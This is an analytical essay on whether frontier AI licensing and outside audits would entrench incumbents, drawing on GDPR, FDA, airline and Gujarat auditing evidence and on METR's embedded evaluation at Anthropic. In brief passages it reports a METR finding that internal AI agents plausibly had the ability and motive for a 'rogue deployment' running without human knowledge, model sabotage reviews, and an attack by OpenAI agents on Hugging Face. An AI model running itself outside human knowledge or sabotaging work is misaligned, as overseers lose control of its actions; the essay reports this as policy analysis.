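A license or an audit keeps out a newcomer only if it turns a plan that would have made money into one that would lose it. Suppose a company expects to earn *P* from its first frontier model, before subtracting what the model costs to build. Building it costs *E*, and complying with the rules costs *C*. Without the rules, the company enters the market if *P* is greater than *E*. With them, it enters if

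*P* > *E* + *C*

The rules therefore stop only companies that expect to earn more than *E* but less than *E* + *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to build and complying with the rules costs $10 million a year for the three years it is on sale. A company that expects to earn $1.3 billion will enter with or without the rules. The rules deter only a company that expects to earn between $1 billion and $1.03 billion, which would have had trouble persuading investors anyway.

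Critics usually compare the cost of compliance with revenue. A cost of $10 million a year is 20 percent of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue and 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion. But the smaller firm would need outside funding to train a frontier model, and $10 million is 1 percent of a $1 billion training budget. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that training a frontier model already cost too much for most firms. Compliance costs as a share of revenue matter more for companies that build products on someone else's model, but most American frontier laws don't cover those companies.

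Waiting for approval can cost a newcomer far more than the paperwork does. If a start-up spends $40 million a month on staff and computers, a six-month wait costs it $240 million, eight times its compliance bill for all three years. An established company also loses from the wait, but it can keep selling its previous model.

The risk of refusal also deters investors, especially if the decision comes after they have paid for training. In the example, the start-up would need about a 79 percent chance of approval to justify spending $1.03 billion to earn $1.3 billion. If the agency decided before training and an application cost $10 million, a chance of about 4 percent would be enough. *Certified Safe* includes both a training authorization and a decision on the finished model. The authorization may deter newcomers less than the later decision, even though it looks like the strictest part of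 the plan.

### The jump at the threshold

An exemption for small developers makes *C* zero below the threshold, but a company that crosses it takes on the whole cost at once. Suppose the $10 million duty begins at $500 million in revenue, and a company otherwise keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit. At $499 million in revenue, it makes about $100 million. At $501 million, it makes about $90 million, and its profit doesn't return to $100 million until revenue reaches about $550 million. Until then, it would earn more by staying just below the threshold. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, an unusual number of firms stop growing just short of that size.

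A successful AI start-up would hardly notice this jump. If its revenue tripled every year, it would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about a month. The jump would matter much more if the company then needed a license, because it might have to stop selling its best model while it waited for one.

Ball would regulate frontier companies rather than models, so that an outdated threshold doesn't catch smaller firms. The rules would cover everything a frontier company trains and how it runs its research. A small firm that cheaply built a model as good as last year's best would be exempt. This protects newcomers well, but it would also exempt a small firm whose model is dangerous.

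### Phone apps after Europe's privacy law

The critics' most striking numbers are about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data and, in many cases, to get users' consent before processing it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps peaked at 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about 32 percent in a year. The rate of new app releases fell by 47 percent.

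Most of the apps that vanished had few users. The economists worried more about the apps that nobody launched, because developers can't reliably predict which will succeed. If they could, higher costs would discourage only apps that hardly anyone wanted. But while the total number of new apps fell 47 percent, the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell almost as much, which is close to what would happen if success were pure luck. Using a model of how people choose apps, the economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

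It is less certain that the GDPR caused all of this. The law covers developers anywhere who handle the data of people in the EU, so Janßen and colleagues had few unaffected apps for comparison and relied mostly on changes over time. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which makes a change in Google's own policies an unlikely explanation, but something else could have affected both stores. In the group's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers show that the law drove out some apps, though the survey left out developers who had quit the business.

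One person can write an app in a few weeks, so compliance may cost as much as entering the market. For a frontier developer, compliance would cost a small fraction of what it takes to enter. The GDPR also reduced what many apps could earn from advertising, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan does not reduce what a developer can charge for its model. California's SB 53 is therefore unlikely to halve the number of new frontier developers.

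The finding about luck does apply here. Anthropic was an unproven start-up in 2021, and a rule that had deterred just one new AI company that year might have deterred the one that became OpenAI's main rival. With so few companies in the market, losing one would matter a great deal, and a statistical study would probably not detect the loss.

### Customers and investors

Small companies can also lose when their customers become cautious. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used, for example to show advertisements. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the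 others.

By the end of 2018 both changes had faded overall. They lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely.

This could happen in AI even if small developers are exempt. A bank may choose a large developer's audited model over a start-up's unaudited one because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The start-up might then have to buy an audit that the law doesn't require. An affordable voluntary audit would help it more than the exemption.

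Investors reacted to the GDPR too. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States after the law took effect, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 34 percent for early-stage deals and about 31 percent for companies that depended heavily on data. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

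This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after study, because a worldwide slump in investment would have affected both places. But it probably exaggerates the total loss if some investors moved their money. When an investor backs an American company instead of a European one, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap widens by two deals.

Uncertainty about what counted as compliance with the GDPR may have put off some investors, according to the study. Frontier start-ups depend on investors even more than most technology companies do, so unclear rules could hurt them before they have to comply. An investor who funds a start-up today has to guess what a license will require in three years. But the study ends less than a year after the GDPR took effect, so it can't show whether investors returned once they understood the law.

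### What drug approval did to new drugs

The 1962 amendments to American drug law are closer to what supporters of licensing want, because they made companies prove that a drug works before selling it. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

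To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, Peltzman built a statistical model using data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than actually appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect resembled a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. His calculation left out safety, which he treated separately in a longer study.

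Fifteen years of data are a weak basis for such a prediction. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, pointed out that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect and that a similar one occurred abroad. Drug companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Gieringer's doubts about Peltzman are more persuasive because he was a critic of the FDA who wanted to let patients buy unapproved drugs with a warning. He still thought the law had done some harm, and cited a study of the 1970s that attributed a 60 percent fall in the rate of new drugs to regulation.

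British data weaken the objection about other countries. Peltzman reported that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971, so if both countries slowed down, the United States slowed down much more.

Gieringer also described drugs that fit the entry model. By the 1970s, companies were leaving some potentially useful drugs off the American market because approval would have cost more than the drugs could earn. Developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Stricter regulation caused only part of that increase, but because the FDA became stricter over time, an estimate of *C* from the year a law passes can be far too low. An AI agency might also become stricter after its first accident.

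Showing that the law protected large companies requires evidence of how it affected companies of different sizes, not just evidence of fewer new drugs. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies by size, using the trend in British research productivity to separate the FDA's effect from other changes. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity. The largest apparently gained overall because they faced less competition.

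This is the best evidence that requiring approval can help the biggest companies even when they have to comply too. It also makes it less reassuring that frontier rules would cover only rich companies. A laboratory with $1 billion to spend is still small next to Google, and a costly approval process could hurt it while strengthening Google's position. The comparison has limits, since a drug company needed a separate approval for each drug, while a frontier developer might release only one or two major models a year.

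*Peltzman Revisited* reports that after Congress lowered barriers for makers of generic drugs in 2017, more of them entered the market and prices fell. It estimates that easier copying discouraged some research on new drugs, but that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from the reduced research. Open-weight models resemble generic drugs because they offer at a low price what the leading developers sold at a high price a few months earlier. A rule that slowed the release of these models would probably raise prices, though it might also give the leading developers more reason to invest.

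### An agency that could say no

Airline regulation is a warning that a regulator can keep out new companies by rejecting their applications, even when the cost of applying doesn't deter them. When the Civil Aeronautics Board began work in 1938, it let the 16 existing airlines keep their routes. By the mid-1970s it had turned down nearly 100 applications from companies that wanted to start new services. A law Congress passed in 1978 took away the board's control over entry.

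Unlike the GDPR, the Civil Aeronautics Board covered only a few large companies, so a regulator can keep out newcomers even when it oversees few companies. But the board's job was to decide whether the public needed another airline. A frontier AI regulator would decide whether a model was safe, as the FAA does for aircraft without considering whether the country needs more of them. The airline case applies to AI licensing only if the agency can consider the state of the market, or can keep a company out by never ruling on its application. A law could prevent much of this by requiring the agency to ignore competition, give reasons for a refusal and decide by a deadline. Disclosure rules carry almost none of this risk, since companies don't need an official's approval to enter the market.

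### What compliance costs a frontier developer

By the official estimate, reporting alone would take companies little time. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for the reports that Biden's executive order required. It estimated that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year across all the affected companies, and it expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about two months of one employee's time each. The estimate covers filling in the reports but not running the safety tests they describe, though the order did not require companies to devise new tests for the reports.

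Outside evaluation can cost much more. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, according to The American Conservative. Anthropic chose this contract voluntarily, and a law might require much less. But if every newcomer had to buy the same service, it would add 20 percent a year to a $1 billion training budget, and the critics would be right.

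The FRONTIER Act, which would impose duties in three tiers, reserves continuous assessment for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Even at Anthropic's price, it would cost them less than 4 percent of revenue. Companies in the middle tier, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would need only a yearly audit. Their AI spending averages at least $333 million a year, so a $10 million audit would add at most about 3 percent to their costs. The audit could still take 20 percent of a company's revenue, because the tier begins at $50 million in revenue. That would hurt a company that is running out of investors' money, but its other costs would be larger.

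A column in Townhall points out that liability, unlike an audit fee, grows with what a product does. But a single lawsuit can still close a start-up. The column's author says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it, so it is a poor source for facts.

### Developers who publish their weights

An open-weight developer can do some of what the laws require as easily as any other developer. It can test a model before release, publish the results and give a government a copy to examine. But Ball notes that it usually can't monitor how people use the model afterwards, and it can't guarantee that the safeguards will stay in place.

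The effect of a law on open models depends on which duties it contains. Developers can still publish their models under a duty to disclose information. A required test before release may delay publication or, if the model fails, prevent it. A duty to monitor every user or shut down every copy would amount to a ban on open models. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, raised this problem, and its sponsor narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer still controlled.

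Incident reporting is less of a burden, but it works badly for open models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for signs of an attack, but it has no such records when other people run the weights it released, so it may learn about an attack from the news.

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open models from some of the documentation that others must provide, unless the model belongs to the most advanced group. American revenue thresholds also help open developers, since a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. These provisions favor open developers over closed ones, whether or not their models are safer.

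The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose liability for altered copies for five years. Developers would find this harder to bear, because an insurer would have to price changes that nobody has made yet. A rich company might take that risk, but a university or a start-up probably could not. Very few universities could afford to train a model large enough for the bill to cover, so the rule would mainly hurt companies that want to publish models near the frontier.

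The American Conservative suspects that open models are the real target of Amodei's proposals, because they may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business, though it acknowledges that he didn't mention them in his September essay. His proposals could still hurt open models. Because published weights can't be recalled, a regulator has reason to decide whether to allow a model before its weights are published. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but he expected this could change with later models.

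Rules in one country can also move the market for open models to another. If American developers stopped publishing their best weights while Chinese companies continued, a start-up that wanted an open model would build on a Chinese one. The start-up might lose little, but American open developers would lose their users, and the available models would be no safer.

### What the companies lobbied for

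OpenAI's lobbying in Europe doesn't fit well with the simplest charge against it, that it asked for licensing to keep out its rivals. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, and had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. Eight days after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days.

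In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The company said the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Because of the cost threshold, the bill would have done little to help a company burden small rivals. It would also have required audits, which gave any company that wanted to avoid them good reason to oppose it.

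By May 2025 Altman had turned against the kind of license he had once requested. He told a Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 the same year. In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company called for mandatory national safety rules.

Anthropic has been more consistent in supporting rules, though not in how strict it wanted them to be. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that the government should control AI development through a system of tests and audits, and *Certified Safe* lists him with Altman among the supporters of approval regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later account that Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure. In 2024 the company asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the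 bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It supported SB 53 the following year, and in 2026 it called for government powers to block a model.

Other rich companies and investors have spent money to stop such rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that opposed strict AI laws and had more than $100 million in commitments. Two years earlier, Brockman had co-written OpenAI's proposal for an international inspection authority. Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the 2026 elections and later took back $25 million, according to a journalist whom thezvi quoted. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

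### Does the record fit capture?

The leading companies split over regulation. If they had seen licensing mainly as protection from newcomers, they should have lobbied for it together, while smaller companies and their investors opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, did oppose the rules. But Meta, which could easily afford to comply, fought them too, perhaps because it had built much of its AI strategy on open models. OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides over SB 1047, and Elon Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI was then a newcomer.

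A more cynical reading fits OpenAI better. A company can earn goodwill by supporting a licensing law that Congress is unlikely to pass, while resisting bills that are closer to passing and would restrict it. This explains OpenAI's behavior from 2023 to 2025 quite well, but its position in September 2026 less well, because the Hugging Face attack had by then made federal rules more likely. We can't tell from its public statements whether OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger or expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence it.

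Motive is also a poor test because critics can say that a company wants protection from rivals if it supports a rule, and that it wants to protect its profits if it opposes the rule. The clauses a company requests are more informative. A company that mainly feared start-ups would ask for low thresholds and procedures that are expensive for newcomers, but Anthropic's draft bill has neither.

The companies' behavior fits Stigler's theory much better on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Preemption can save large developers money without keeping anyone out. OpenAI preferred federal rules to SB 1047 when no comparable federal rules existed. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's federal lobbyist, defended the preemption clause in the company's draft by comparing it to nuclear safety, where federal law also overrides state law. He said the override should be narrow and come only with a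 very strong federal standard. thezvi replied that the draft was not such a standard.

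## Can outside auditors be competent and independent?

The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill and the White House accord differ a great deal, but all three rely on outsiders to check what a developer does. This works only if the outsiders can find problems and are willing to report them. A skilled auditor who hopes the company will hire them again next year may be less useful than a less skilled auditor with no such interest.

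### What an audit can check

Suppose a developer's published plan says it will test every new model for hacking ability before its own engineers start using it. An auditor can check whether the company did so by comparing the date on the test report with the dates in the access records, and by asking a few engineers what happened. This is a compliance audit, and it requires access to documents, records and staff but hardly any to the model. It is the easiest kind of audit because the company has already written down the standard. It also reveals the least, because the company chooses that standard and can pass without doing much if it promises little. Even then, the wording can lead to disputes, as it did between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex.

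It is harder to judge whether the plan is adequate, meaning that following it would keep the danger acceptably low. The auditor has to assess the design of the hacking test, the score at which the company would stop, the protection of the weights and the ways employees use unreleased models. She needs the unredacted plan, internal test results and records of internal use, and she needs to know enough to have written a better plan herself. She also has no settled standard to apply. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), there is little agreement about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

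An auditor's hardest task is to determine whether a particular model is safe. The auditor needs access to the model itself, with its safeguards both on and off, and details of its training and its behavior inside the company. Because a model can pass every existing test and still be dangerous, the auditor can usually report only that a thorough search found no evidence of danger.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the FRONTIER Act would require an auditor to certify only that middle-tier developers follow their own plans, while a licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate. The largest developers would have to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic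 risk. The verifier, a private firm, would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, which is partly a political judgment that technical skill cannot settle.

Auditors see much more than they did in 2023. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which examined GPT-4 before its release. It later asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release.

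METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models. It read the unredacted report and a draft of the company's internal review, received written answers, and interviewed key employees. The following year it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This conclusion was unflattering to the companies, which is some evidence that evaluators can have access and still be frank.

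### Factories in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

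At about half the plants, chosen at random, a lottery assigned the auditor and a common pool paid a fixed fee, so the plant could not choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment. Engineers later returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been accurate earned more. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

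Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement cannot have come from hiring better people.

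The plants that got honest auditors also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate change compared with the normal differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, whose operators had reason to worry because the regulator did punish extreme violations. Honest reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had lacked that power.

The researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't show whether the lottery, the common pool or the rechecks mattered most. The comparison with AI also weakens as audits become more ambitious. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney, and a second auditor can reread the same access records or rerun the same hacking test. But if two experts disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate, a recheck doesn't show that either was dishonest. An auditor who wants to please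 a client therefore has the most freedom on judgments like this, which are also the most important.

### What Boeing left out

Amodei and *Certified Safe* both use aircraft certification as their model, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so Boeing employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

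The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In Boeing's early design, it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but important parts of the FAA did not learn of the change or understand what it meant. The software could also act on data from a single sensor. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

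In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. A House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did the FAA's checking said they had felt undue pressure.

Outside evaluators at an AI company would not be its employees, which removes the most obvious fault in Boeing's case. But they would still face the problem the FAA had with MCAS, when it approved a description of the software that was no longer true. Developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, so someone who reviews a model in March has to find out what the company changed in April, preferably without relying on the company to report it. This is a good argument for keeping evaluators inside the company between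 reviews.

### Choosing one's own examiner

The FRONTIER Act would repair some of what went wrong in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, new system | FRONTIER Act, largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The developer, among licensed verifiers |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool | The developer, subject to rules not yet written |
| Who rechecks | Nobody, as a routine | Engineers, at a random sample of plants | The Commerce Department can order a new assessment |

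The bill would bar a developer and its yearly compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. This prevents a crude bribe, but the auditor may still hope that the company will hire her again. The Commerce Department would set the conflict-of-interest rules for the verifiers of the largest developers.

Some people worry about "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the verifier most likely to approve. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, all honest, and each has a 30 percent chance of taking a lenient view of a doubtful safety plan. If the department assigned one by lottery, the developer would get a lenient one 30 percent of the time. If the developer can learn their views before hiring, and the views are unrelated, the chance that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent.

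Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, expects competition to improve the verifiers' methods. Whether it does depends on what the customers want. Auditors in Gujarat competed to supply low readings because that was what the plants paid for. Fathom responds that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

The details of that power are better than I expected. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. Their reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, making it hard for the company to suppress one or negotiate over a draft.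 Verifiers would also have to describe any important limits on what they were allowed to see.

A revocation might still come too late, because a bad approval can go unnoticed for years if the model does no harm. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it removes a reason to be careful that supporters of liability would want to keep.

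Congress could bring the bill closer to the Gujarat system without much redrafting. The bill already provides for fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and similar fees could go into a common fund to pay verifiers. The department could also assign the verifiers, or at least order new assessments of a random sample. The bill currently allows the department to order new assessments to "reproduce or validate" findings, but doesn't require it to.

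CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed mandatory outside reviews. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House work on AI, has said that outside audits alone are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter. Government reviewers would not depend on a client for their fees, but they would revive the doubts about expertise and political pressure that senators raised in 2023.

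### Evaluators at a desk inside the company

Anthropic has started arranging outside evaluation without waiting for a law to require it. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed evaluators in the company with roughly an employee's access, and Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards.

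Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The American Conservative instead reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. The figure is a forecast of investment, not a fee, so it does not imply that a yearly audit would cost a start-up $200 million. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. It said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

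On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that frontier companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with an evaluator, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business. In December 2025 it had formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers, and it planned to train about 30,000 of its staff. A firm of Accenture's size could easily survive without Anthropic's evaluation contract, but it would not want to tell its customers that the model it had just installed for them was dangerous.

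The arrangement with METR is stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR covers its own costs, and since October six of its employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

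The right to redact has already greatly limited what one audit could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers cannot check most of the evidence for the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

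A regulator could help by reading what the public can't. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could see a verifier's full report and supporting material on request, and challenge a redaction as too broad. Some people don't trust METR, but without such a law readers have to rely on it.

### The ties between METR and Anthropic

The American Conservative's charge against METR concerns a donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. David Sacks has also questioned METR's independence, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

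According to AFP, METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both accounts can be true, since a foundation is not an AI company. METR also has plenty of money from other sources. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments, raised over six months, which is enough that it need not fear losing a fee from any developer.

I don't think the family connection shows that METR would hide a danger at Anthropic. Having a donor whose co-founder later joined the company is a much weaker tie than taking an evaluation fee from it, and METR has published unflattering conclusions about Anthropic's internal agents. Shared beliefs may matter more than money. Many people at both organizations thought advanced AI might be catastrophic long before most legislators did. Someone with that view would be keen to catch a developer taking risks, but might also be too ready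 to accept evidence that AI is speeding up and that the government should intervene. METR's November finding helped Amodei's case for rules that would bind his competitors. A second evaluator from outside the circle of people who worry about AI catastrophes would be very useful for checking claims of that kind.

METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which no American law requires a developer to grant. If METR published a harsh report, it could lose that access and its value to donors. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose the reviewers. A legal right of access would do more for METR's independence than another foundation grant.

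Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters. Those in the lowest tier, which currently includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they examine. Even a financially independent evaluator may be unable to warn anyone if it needs permission to publish.

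### Too few people

The number of evaluators is a simpler problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag for its article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people who must read a company's internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests will leave a good deal unread. Krell would still rather have them there than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive, calling the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

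Rotating auditors is hard when the profession barely exists. Frontier developers would like to hire most of the people who could judge their safety plans, and can offer them shares, which a nonprofit can't. An evaluator who hopes to work at the company next year has a conflict of interest even if nobody has paid her. Gujarat's lottery also relied on many auditors who could do roughly the same job. With only three qualified firms, a lottery would still prevent the developer from choosing its auditor, but each firm would soon know every client well.

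Evaluators can also leak secrets, and one with access to several developers' systems is an obvious target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but developers can reasonably ask how secure an evaluator is before they give it weights or training details.

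The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act anticipated a shortage of verifiers. The largest developers would not need one until a year after the government had licensed a verifier able to take on a client. Verifiers could subcontract specialized work but would remain responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry.

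*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that a shortage of assessors could limit which companies can compete. It compares this to a city that would stop building bridges if three firms did all the inspections and each appointment took nine months. The comparison is a little unfair to the bill, because a developer could release a model without waiting for its verifier's approval. Still, a company that couldn't find a verifier once it was required to have one could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a shortage would give the few licensed firms a lot of power over price.

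### Saying how deep an audit went

The word "audit" can mean a week spent reading documents or a year inside the company, and a customer or legislator who sees it in a press release can't tell which. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At level 1 an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, and at level 4 verification is continuous and strong enough to withstand deliberate deception by the developer.

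The scale would let governments ask for more certainty when the stakes are higher. A law could accept a limited check of a developer in the middle tier and require a deeper one for a company whose models help build their successors. The highest level is still more of a research goal than an available service. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know, for example, that the model she tested was the one the company was running, and that the company was not running another copy on a server she didn't know about.

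A grade would have to come with a statement of what the auditor checked, because an auditor who spent a year inside a company and saw every record could establish beyond doubt that the company had followed its plan, and the plan could still be bad.

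## Can companies be left to act on their own until more is known?

METR's six evaluators work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and no American law would stop the company from ending their access. Many opponents of regulation think voluntary arrangements like this are enough until governments understand the technology better. Supporters of regulation reply that by then the technology may be too hard to control.

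### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. People now call this Collingridge's dilemma. Oil companies, for example, began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, and the United States did not completely ban it in fuel for ordinary cars until 1996. (That example favors early regulation more than most, because some doctors had warned about lead from the start.)

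Governments could regulate frontier AI too early or too late. Amodei thought detailed laws written in 2023 would have missed the main dangers. But a developer cannot take back weights it has published, and every year more companies build their work around models that a later law might restrict.

Both sides fear an irreversible mistake. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes the case for acting early. If a government waits for proof that a model gives attackers a dangerous ability they don't already have, that ability may have spread before the proof arrives. The argument for waiting is that controls on a widely available ability hurt American companies and their allies while denying a determined enemy very little. Critics such as Dickinson add that a bad rule may last for decades.

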